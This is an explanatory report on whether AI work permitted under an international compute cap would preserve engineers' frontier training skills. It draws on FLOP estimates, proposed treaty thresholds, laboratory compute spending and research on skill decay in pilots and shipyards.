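# Whether AI work allowed under a compute cap keeps frontier training skills current

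## Compute caps, breakout time and the skills of frontier training

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. Several groups have proposed one as the core of an international agreement to slow or halt the development of the most powerful systems. They reason that the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Much AI work would remain legal under a cap. Companies could still train small models, adjust the large models they already own, and sell access to them. Scientists could build models of proteins or the weather, and safety researchers could continue much as before.

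Suppose such a cap comes into force and bars a laboratory from the large training run it had planned for the following year. The engineers who would have done the run keep their jobs and work on whatever the agreement permits. Three years later the agreement collapses, or their government decides to break it. Whether the engineers could still do the run affects how much warning the other parties would get, and no published study appears to measure this.

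Three years is short compared with the delays that have been proposed. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that might have to last for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. No government has agreed to anything like this. The Center for American Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" at a public event on September 8, 2026, and gave as his reason that China would not.

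### Training, serving and the count of operations

A large language model begins as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with more or less random values. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of setting them. The model predicts each next token, or fragment of text, in a very large dataset, and a training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. Post-training is further training of a pretrained model. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts. In inference serving, a company runs the finished model on chips to answer requests, without changing the parameters.

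The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues classes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, which has a separate, lower compute cap. An engineer who trained an old model on a vast new dataset would therefore be doing post-training under the treaty, even though the work and the skills it uses are the same as in pretraining.

The usual measure of a run's size is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, separate this total from FLOPS, with a capital S, which is the speed of a chip or cluster in operations per second. A compute cap limits the total. For today's language models a rule of thumb estimates it well:

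C = 6ND

Here C is the training FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about four more operations. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for them N counts only the active ones.

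Take a model with 37 billion active parameters and a dataset of 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Those are the dimensions of V3, the model from which the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1. Scher and colleagues put R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth higher than the formula's estimate. That is fairly close, since the formula leaves out post-training and some of the computation that relates distant tokens to each other. Their draft forbids new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so repeating the V3 run would take about three times the permitted compute.

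The length of the run depends on how well the engineers use their machines. Nvidia's H100, the chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit of computing capacity, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real jobs run well below that peak, partly because chips wait for data from memory or from one another. The share of the peak they reach is called utilization. At an assumed utilization of 40 percent, the run above needs about 96,000 chip-days, or 48 days on 2,000 chips. A less skilled team that reaches only 20 percent needs 96 days on the same machines. Both runs have the same FLOP total under the formula, so a cap would apply to them equally.

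Serving an answer takes far less compute than training because it needs only the forward pass, at two operations per active parameter per token. A thousand-token reply from this model takes about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, less than a tenth of a second of one H100's peak output. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A company with millions of users also needs many chips for serving, but it can divide them among separate copies of the model. In a large pretraining run, all the chips normally work in step, and one failure can halt them all.

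### Breakout time and tacit knowledge

Breakout time is how long a party would take to obtain a forbidden system after deciding to break the agreement. The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy. Negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal wanted to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. A forum post, *AI breakout time* (2026), applies the idea to an AI pause, with a target of two to three years.

Writers on AI define breakout time with different start and end points. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, uses three versions: the time an actor would need for a particular prohibited activity, the time to succeed "once efforts start in earnest", and the time to advance in secret beyond the permitted level of capability. The second version could leave out the months that a state spends reassembling a team. The forum post's definition leaves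 out more, because it covers only the time "a skilled team with capacious resources" would need and so assumes the team is already skilled. If three years of other work had dulled the team's skills, breakout time on this definition would stay the same while the real delay grew.

Estimates of breakout time focus mainly on hardware. The MIRI team's questions about compute breakout time concern how fast a state could make chips or build hidden data centers. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a party give four months' notice before withdrawing, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues leaves existing chips in place for permitted uses, though they admit this may make breakout too quick. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments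 scrapped both the chips and the industry that makes them. A party that broke out of such a treaty would already have its chips, so a lack of know-how would be one of the few things left that could slow it down.

Some of that know-how is tacit knowledge, meaning skill held by people and teams that written instructions do not fully convey. An engineer who has worked on several long training runs may see from the shape of an error curve that something is going wrong, yet be unable to write down the rule she is using. Algorithmic secrets, which the MIRI team lists among the things that might affect breakout times, are easier to preserve. A laboratory can write down a secret training recipe and still have all of it three years later, though a thief could copy the document in an afternoon. Tacit knowledge is harder to steal, but it can be lost when the people who have it change jobs, retire or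 forget.

Tacit knowledge of how to train AI may also come to matter less. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) treats tacit knowledge as a barrier to building the bomb that advanced AI tools could lower, and models two or three more states secretly trying to build one once that happens. AI could similarly lower the barrier to training AI. A cap leaves existing models in use, and *AI breakout time* argues that these already help researchers improve training pipelines and so speed up work on the next models. A team that has lost some of its training skills might recover part of them by asking existing models for help.

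Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, and Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret program without anyone noticing. The MIRI agenda calls human expertise "a critical node" for governance and says it is neglected. These remarks concern researchers who could improve the methods. A breakout would also need people who can keep a large cluster running, and they are partly a different group.

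### Two meanings of "current"

A laboratory's skills can be current in two senses: it can still do what it could do when the cap took effect, or it can do what the best laboratory in the world does today. In ordinary competition the second sense matters more, and a team that made no progress for three years would be far behind even if it had forgotten nothing. Under a halt that binds everyone, the frontier largely stops advancing too, so keeping current is mostly a matter of retaining the skills a laboratory already has.

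Finke points out, however, that a ceiling on training compute does not by itself pause AI development, since better data and algorithms keep improving the models that fit under it. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Even at the slowest rate, three years would cut the requirement by a factor of 27, and a model as capable as the one in the worked case would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If a treaty capped compute but left research free, the laboratory's own engineers would keep advancing training methods through their permitted work, though their experience of very large runs would become dated. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research and limit the medium-sized runs they allow to a list of approved techniques. That would hold back new methods much more, while the engineers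 doing those runs would keep practising the old ones.

The time a country would need to catch up in secret can shrink during a pause in AI development if computing power keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two rival countries stop advancing their AI while their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. The trailing country starts six months behind. It would need 12 months of secret work to catch the halted leader if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year of compliance, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. Gan calls the calibration illustrative and does not offer the figures as estimates.

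The model does not account for staff losing skills. It assumes research capacity only grows, so if skills do fade during a pause, catching up would take longer than the model estimates. The model also assumes that compute doubles six times in three years, which makes the stock 64 times as large. Much of that equipment would never have been used for a run of the forbidden size, so even engineers who remembered everything about the old clusters would still have something to learn.

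The debate about "overhang", the fear that a pause stores up progress which then arrives in a rush, also overlooks skill decay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a leading laboratory that stops doing bigger runs for a while and later resumes would continue at its old rate or catch up to where it would have been. It expects something in between but does not claim to know where. Both cases assume that the laboratory restarts from at least the point where it stopped. If skills decay, it may first have to work its way back to that point.

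### Eight skills

An engineer can use some frontier training skills daily for years while others go unused, so it helps to consider each skill separately. The following eight cover most of what a large pretraining run takes.

| Skill | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Data preparation | Collecting, cleaning and filtering the dataset, and choosing how much of each kind of material goes in |
| Architecture and hyperparameter choice | Fixing the model's design and the settings of the training process, such as how far each step moves the parameters |
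| Distributed training software | Writing the code that splits one model and its data across many chips and combines their results |
| Kernels and number formats | Writing the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on each chip, and deciding how many bits each number needs |
| Cluster operation | Keeping chips, network, storage, power and cooling at work, and finding and replacing parts that fail |
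| Managing a long run | Watching a job for weeks, saving its state, and deciding when to restart it, go back or change a setting |
| Evaluation | Measuring what the model can do, during training and after, and telling a real gain from a fault in the test |
| Coordinating a large team | Dividing the work among specialists, settling who may change what, and carrying lessons from one run to the next |

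The boundaries between rows are drawn for convenience, and in a small team one person may cover several. The treaty by Scher and colleagues provides a partial check on the list. It defines the "methods used to create frontier models" as including architectures, optimizers (the rules for updating parameters), data curation, data generation and strategies for running chips in parallel, which fall mostly under the first three rows. It leaves out operating a cluster, managing a long run and coordinating a team, which is natural because its purpose is to define techniques that an inspector can approve or forbid. Tacit knowledge probably matters most in these omitted rows too, though this is a judgment and nobody seems to have measured it.

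Data preparation and the choice of architecture largely determine how much capability a training run gets from each FLOP. Software, kernels, cluster operation and run management determine how quickly the machines complete the computation, and whether the run finishes at all. These skills probably also differ in how well practice on small runs carries over to large ones. For architecture and hyperparameters, engineers can use a scaling ladder, a series of small training runs of increasing size whose results help them predict and configure a larger one. Cluster operation has no obvious equivalent, and a technician who has spent three years looking after a hundred chips has had little practice for looking after ten thousand.

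## How much frontier work a cap of a given height leaves legal

The height of a compute cap, and what negotiators limit besides FLOP, determine whether an engineer could still run ten thousand chips on one job. Existing proposals differ widely on both. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the easiest to work through because it gives numbers for its limits and explains most of them.

### The limits in the draft treaty

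The draft lets anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. It requires advance approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and bans larger ones. It caps post-training at 10²³ FLOP, including for large models that companies already own. Companies can serve those models without a FLOP limit, though Barnett warns that inference would also need monitoring if somebody had already built a catastrophically dangerous model.

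To get a training run approved, the government concerned must give the treaty's technical body all the training code, supervised access to all the data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China must then visit the data center and approve the run in writing, and either country can refuse or ask for changes. During the run, the technical body can request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

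The inspectors check the code against a list of approved techniques, the AI Technique Whitelist. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, they would probably allow monitored runs to use algorithms that existed before the agreement and treat any later algorithm as a sign of illegal research. An engineer could therefore keep using a 2025 optimizer with a 2025 architecture for as long as the treaty lasted, but could not try a replacement on any run large enough to need approval.

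The rules also affect how a team manages a long run. When the error curve looks wrong, engineers may go back to an earlier saved state, skip some of the data or reduce the step size. Under the draft, the technical body approves a set of small modifications before the run begins, and the developer reports each one it makes. The team would still learn to recognise trouble and apply the standard remedies, but it would get less practice at improvising, which is probably the hardest part of the skill to write down.

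The list excludes runs below 10²² FLOP, but the draft's separate restrictions on research apply to runs of any size. A student could train a small language model without telling anyone, yet the same run could be illegal if she were looking for a way to make training general-purpose models dramatically cheaper.

A carve-out clause could leave more frontier work legal. It allows exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the technical body considers safe, though the United States and China can each veto any exception. Some exceptions would only make approval easier between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Others could permit supervised runs above the ban threshold, and the clause sets no limit on their size. A very large run for a self-driving system would need people who can operate a cluster and split a model across its chips, much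 as a language model would. One exception for a run that large could therefore preserve more of this experience than all the smaller runs combined.

### Why the ban starts at 10²⁴

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they cap training FLOP, which can be calculated in advance. Nobody knows how many FLOP a superintelligence would take, so they set the cap slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek's 2025 models, which they do not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. MIRI expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and the low cap leaves a margin for algorithms to improve in that time.

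A higher threshold would have made inspection easier, because inspectors are more likely to notice 100,000 chips on a 10²⁶ FLOP run than 1,000 chips on a 10²⁴ FLOP run. MIRI gave this little weight and set the 10²² FLOP threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. It set the post-training limit because 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released the parameters of many of these models, so governments cannot stop people from using them but could still prevent large modifications.

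These reasons concern how dangerous the models are and how easily inspectors could enforce the rules, not how much practice the permitted runs would give engineers. The team presents the figures as best guesses, and its draft lets the head of the technical body change them immediately for up to 30 days if waiting would create a security risk.

### Other proposed caps

The compute thresholds in proposed bans span a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of methods for enforcing AI agreements, covers eight proposals, of which only four specify compute thresholds and the rest concentrate on verification. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews an overlapping set and includes thresholds above which a developer would face regulation instead of a ban. The table combines the two reviews.

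| Proposal or law | Ban above | Other lines |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval above 10²²; ban on post-training above 10²³ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None listed |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Only a joint international laboratory may train above 10²³ |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence or monitoring above 10²⁵; limits on computing speed |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence or monitoring above 10²⁵; higher limits on computing speed |
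| Trager and colleagues | None listed | Regulation above 10²⁴ |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | None listed | Regulation above 10²⁵ |
| EU AI Act | None | Models above 10²⁵ count as posing "systemic risk" |

The EU threshold is as high as the cap that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, but it does not stop anyone from training a larger model. European engineers' skills could fade for other reasons, but this law leaves them free to practise at any scale. Scholefield and colleagues propose something closer to the EU approach than to a cap. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold, developers above it would have to undergo audits, and governments would pause development only where an institute found an unacceptable risk.

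Staff at Bilge's joint laboratory could legally train models up to 250 times the size allowed to everyone else, which would keep their skills current. If the agreement collapsed, they could take this experience home. A country that had sent no one would be worse placed, even if it had just as many chips.

All these limits depend on being able to count operations on other people's machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals as still concepts or in early negotiation, and finds that they rely on tools, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet good enough. The draft by Scher and colleagues would initially station inspectors in data centers instead.

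### From operations to models and machines

The formula C = 6ND turns a cap into a model size once the developer has chosen how much data to use. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens for each parameter, which comes from experiments on how to get the lowest error from a fixed amount of compute. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives C = 120N², and therefore:

N = √(C/120)

The next table applies this to caps of different heights and shows how long a run at each cap would take on 1,024 or 16,384 H100 chips, at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic.

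| Training FLOP | Parameters | Tokens | Time on 1,024 chips | Time on 16,384 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 9 billion | 0.18 trillion | 7 hours | 26 minutes |
| 10²³ | 29 billion | 0.58 trillion | 2.9 days | 4.3 hours |
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 29 days | 43 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 286 days | 18 days |
| 10²⁶ | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 years | 179 days |
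| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 78 years | 4.9 years |

Raising the cap tenfold allows a model only about three times as large, because the dataset grows along with the model. The times are somewhat optimistic because they assume 40 percent utilization, and many real jobs achieve less. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, makes the same assumption.

Developers do not have to follow the rule of thumb. DeepSeek trained V3 on 400 tokens for each active parameter, since a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to serve. Engineers under a cap could do the opposite and train a very large model on few tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion active parameters would reach 10²⁴ FLOP after about 170 billion tokens. It would perform poorly for its size, but the engineers would still have to split a trillion parameters across many chips and keep those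 chips synchronized. A FLOP cap therefore does not set a maximum model size, and a team that cared more about practice than about the finished product could train a model this large.

A cap also doesn't limit the number of chips. A run's FLOP total is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, utilization and running time, so a team can use 16 times as many chips if it stops after a sixteenth of the time. The job that takes 29 days on 1,024 chips takes under two days on 16,384. Both runs use 10²⁴ FLOP, but the engineers practise different things. The shorter run lets them find out whether their software works across 16,384 chips and deal with the first hardware failures. The longer run gives them a month of watching a job and deciding when to step in, but on a much smaller machine. The cap rules out running 16,384 chips for 29 days, which would take 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

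The same large cluster could also repeat the two-day exercise continuously, completing about 200 runs at the cap in a year. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would have to approve each run and might well question the need for so many. A treaty with a FLOP cap but no approval process would offer no obvious ground for stopping the repeat runs.

Some proposals also limit speed. *How to Catch a GPU* lists limits of 10¹⁹ operations per second in Miotti's proposal and 10²⁰ in Aguirre's. If these refer to peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, the largest cluster allowed under Miotti's limit would take almost eight years to reach his cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and a 100-day run would use about 3.5 × 10²⁵. His speed limit would therefore restrict most developers long before the cap on total FLOP did. Engineers could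 still practice on 10,000 chips for months at a time, which the lower FLOP caps prevent.

The draft by Scher and colleagues limits the number of chips only outside monitored facilities, where nobody may have a cluster larger than 16 H100s. They calculate that such a cluster would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. Large monitored data centers may stay where they are, but the draft lets the technical body restrict the connections between their chips. Training with current methods needs much faster connections than answering users' requests does, so slow cables would prevent large training jobs without stopping a company from serving users. For engineers who write distributed training software, slow cables could matter more than the exact height of the cap, because they would rule out even the two-day exercise.

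### How much of a laboratory's research would stay legal

A laboratory does many other training runs before the final one that produces a famous model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power in AI, estimated how OpenAI's 2024 spending divided between final runs and the other runs. It started from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which put the company's costs at $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years, which implied $2 billion of research spending in 2024. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates research from training, so Epoch combined them into $5 billion for research and development.

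Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025. It started the window a quarter late because models usually come out some time after training. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it estimated the training FLOP and converted them into dollars. By its estimate, the final runs cost about $500 million in total, a tenth of the research and development total.

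The estimate is rough because the investor documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last months of the year, and because the ranges for GPT-4.5 are wide. Multiplying all the low figures gives about $130 million for that run, and multiplying all the high ones gives about $1.2 billion, though neither extreme is likely.

Newer evidence comes from two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train. Final runs took 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, against 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a single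 video model whose cost Denain and Wu could only guess at.

The share of OpenAI's research and development compute that goes to final training runs may have fallen since. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI was on track to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, even though the final run for GPT-5 was probably smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. AI 2027 forecasts that the leading company will devote 35 percent of its compute to experiments and 20 percent to training runs, but this is not data about a real laboratory.

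A cap could restrict part of the 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute that went to work other than final runs, because that work includes trial runs that may themselves be far above the cap. Epoch's figures for GPT-4.5 imply a final run of between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 40 percent utilization. A trial run a tenth of that size would still be at least 12 times the limit in the draft treaty. Some of the other spending went on generating synthetic data, which is inference, so a cap on training would not affect it. No public figures break down the rest by run size.

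The share of runs that a cap leaves legal can differ widely from the share of compute. Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory carries out one final run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, 40 trial runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each and 1,000 experiments of 10²³ FLOP each. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow only the experiments, which make up 96 percent of the runs but a sixth of the compute. Raising the cap to 10²⁵ FLOP would also allow the trial runs and bring the legal share of compute to five sixths.

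A given cap also restricts a small laboratory less than a large one. Z.ai spent about $27 million on the final runs of all the models it released in the period. At $2 per chip-hour and 25 percent utilization, that buys about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have let Z.ai continue almost as before, while forbidding the main runs of a company like OpenAI. After a few years under such a cap, Z.ai's engineers might have trained models at their company's largest scale more recently than OpenAI's engineers had at theirs.

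Final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending. As Denain and Wu point out, chips used for experiments spend more time idle, between jobs or while somebody fixes a bug, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on final training. A cap on each run also does not limit total compute. At $2 per chip-hour, a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs about $1.4 million, so the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on everything except final runs would pay for more than 3,000 such runs.

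The number of those runs a treaty allowed would depend on what it counted as a single run. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes large-scale hyperparameter searches in its definition of a training run, so if a laboratory trained a hundred related models to find the best settings, inspectors might add them together. The draft's research restrictions would have a larger effect, because laboratories do many of their experiments to find better training methods, and the draft forbids much of that work at any scale. A FLOP cap alone would allow all 1,000 small experiments in the example, but this draft would allow perhaps only a minority of them.

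Staff time would be the most useful measure for judging whether skills stay current, but no published breakdown of it seems to exist. It may not track either of the other measures, since one researcher may start a dozen small experiments in an afternoon, while a final run can occupy a large team for months. Some work, such as cleaning data, serves runs of every size. In a 2025 interview cited in the draft's commentary, David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would give a very large compute budget for building a frontier model to fewer than 150 people. If these people spend most of their time on the largest runs, a cap could leave 96 percent of a laboratory's runs legal and still take away most of their practice.

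## How complex technical skills fade without practice

Whether engineers could return to the largest runs after three years of other work depends on how quickly their skills fade and how closely the permitted work must resemble the old work to maintain them. Psychologists have studied these questions in individuals and economists in factories, but apparently neither has studied them in an AI training team that had to stop.

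### People who stop practising

Psychologists use the term skill decay for the loss of a trained skill during a period without use. In a typical experiment, people train until they reach a set standard, leave the task alone for days or months, and then take a second test. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined the results of such experiments from about 50 articles. They expressed each result as an effect size:

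d = (average score at the later test − average score just after training) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between people. If d is −1 and the scores follow a bell curve, the average person on the later test scores lower than about 84 percent of the group did right after training.

| Time without practice | Average d | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 0.02 | 3 |
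| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 | 3 |

The losses do not grow steadily with time, probably because each row averages different experiments on different tasks. Half of the results come from tests between a day and a week after training. Only three come from tests after more than a year, the period that matters for a treaty. The paper's abstract also gives a different figure for those three, −1.4, which Arthur and colleagues interpret as the average person performing at less than 92 percent of their former level. But a d of −1.4 means that the average person would score below about 92 percent of newly trained people, which does not show how much their actual performance dropped.

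Performance declined less on physical tasks, which depend on strength or coordination (−0.75), than on cognitive tasks such as solving problems and making decisions (−1.15). Training a frontier model takes almost no physical skill, so on this evidence engineers would be among the people who forget more. However, Arthur and colleagues excluded experiments in which people mentally rehearsed the task, because they counted rehearsal as practice. An engineer who discusses old failures with colleagues, or plans a run she may not carry out, is rehearsing and might forget less.

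Arthur and colleagues found the biggest difference between people who took the second test in the same place and by the same procedure as the first (−0.94) and people for whom something had changed (−2.07). The figure for changed conditions rests on four results and comes from changes such as a different room. People often take the difference as support for realistic training, and Arthur and colleagues recommend making training as similar as possible to the job. But it doesn't measure how well a small version of a task preserves skill at a large one.

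*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer review with far more data on long gaps, combines 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, all on skills with a physical component. People who did not use a skill lost half their training gains after about 6.5 months on tests of accuracy and about 13 months on tests of speed. The review grew out of a dissertation by Tatel (2023), *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, which covers medical procedures such as inserting a breathing tube, along with military, sporting and laboratory tasks. Engineers do little like this at work, so these figures are at best a rough guide for them.

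Tatel found that accuracy fell by an average of 0.08 standard deviations a month. The monthly loss was 0.06 smaller where people had occasional chances to perform the task during the gap. Only a tenth of the results on accuracy involved such chances, and Tatel found no reliable effect on speed. Still, the finding suggests that a little practice of the real task may greatly reduce the loss of skill. An engineer who took part in one very large run a year might keep much more of her skill than one who took part in none.

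People also retained real-world tasks better than laboratory ones, and complex tasks somewhat better than simple ones, though the effect of complexity was not reliable for every measure. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a thesis reviewing studies of workplace training, likewise reports only modest decay for complex tasks, but it also links greater cognitive demands to more decay. Managing a long training run is complex and cognitively demanding, so these findings give conflicting predictions about how quickly the skill would fade.

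Early experiments that Tatel reviews found that people whose skills had faded regained their old level in far fewer attempts than they had first needed. Many studies may understate the initial loss, because they average the first attempt after a gap with later ones, when people have already begun to relearn. The initial loss hardly matters to a typist, who can simply try again, but a training team's first attempt after a gap could be a run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

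### Pilots who let the computer fly

Airline pilots are a closer comparison than people who have stopped working altogether. They fly regularly, but automatic systems now do much of what pilots used to do by hand. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a NASA Boeing 747-400 simulator with some of those systems switched off. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying experience, including 623 in the previous year.

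Casner and colleagues describe the pilots as rusty but found their skills at handling the aircraft largely intact. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot and the related guidance displays all turned off. When the pilots flew an arrival that way, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities and from the assigned altitude five times. With the autopilot on, they never strayed from the course and strayed from the altitude once.

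The pilots did much worse at navigation. A flight management computer normally tracks the aircraft's position and sets up each leg of the route. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do early in their careers and none had practised since. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the equipment to a beacon, but the pilots had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next. Seven misjudged where they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors that the researchers recorded.

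The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but when one altimeter gave a false reading, only 11 of the 16 compared it with the others in the cockpit, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times.

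Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses. They did no better than the other nine in any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest the courses may cover only a few familiar failures. Engineers who had practised only the draft treaty's pre-approved remedies could have a similar problem on a much larger machine.

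The pilots' attention may have mattered as well. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and took longer to sort out the failed airspeed readings. Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they closely follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they don't.

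This study was small and did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it cannot show how much each had forgotten. It also cannot show whether mind-wandering caused the errors. An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues set out to follow up, measured forgetting directly. Its researchers trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them from flying for four months. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their sense of the aircraft's position deteriorated. Under American rules, which reflect this difference, a pilot can still fly alone by sight after almost two years without flying, but cannot fly by instruments after more than six months.

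### Factories that slow down

An organisation's skill includes its tools, routines and division of labour as well as what its employees remember. Economists usually measure it indirectly, through costs. In many factories the labour needed for each unit falls by a roughly constant percentage every time the factory's experience doubles. This is the learning curve:

H = aK⁻ᵇ

H is the hours of labour per unit, K is the stock of experience, a sets the scale and b measures how fast the factory learns. In the simplest version K is everything the factory has ever made, so it can never fall. To allow for forgetting, economists let part of the stock disappear each month:

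K(t) = rK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here r is the share of experience the factory retains from one month to the next, and q is the number of units it makes each month.

Suppose a factory makes 10 aircraft a month and retains 95 percent of its experience. K settles at 200, because at that level the factory loses 10 units of experience a month and gains 10. Now orders collapse and it makes only two aircraft a month. K falls until losses and gains balance again. At that point K = rK + q, which rearranges to:

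K = q/(1 − r) = 2/0.05 = 40

So a low rate of continued output keeps experience (K) from falling below 40. After three years K is still 65, compared with 32 if the factory had closed. If each doubling of experience cuts labour by 20 percent, an aircraft would take 43 percent more hours after three years of slow production than at full output, and 81 percent more after three years of closure.

In this model, as long as the factory forgets at all, cutting output to a fifth eventually cuts experience to a fifth. The retention rate, r, affects only how quickly that happens. The next table starts from a factory that has long been at full output and uses a range of monthly losses reported for wartime shipyards.

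| Experience lost each month | Left after 1 year closed | Left after 3 years closed | Left after 1 year at a fifth of output | Left after 3 years at a fifth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 69% | 33% | 76% | 47% |
| 6% | 48% | 11% | 58% | 29% |
| 15% | 14% | 0.3% | 31% | 20% |
| 25% | 3% | under 0.01% | 23% | 20% |

During the Second World War, American shipyards built large numbers of standard cargo vessels called Liberty ships. According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post that relays figures from the writer César Hidalgo, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple estimated in 1990 that the yards lost 15 to 25 percent of their knowledge a month. The post gives a later estimate of 3 to 6 percent by the economist Peter Thompson, and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6 percent, but at 3 percent it would take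 almost two years.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used records from the US National Archives. Its summary reports that forgetting was much slower than earlier work had found and "may well be zero". If it were zero, r would equal 1 and a closed yard would keep all its experience.

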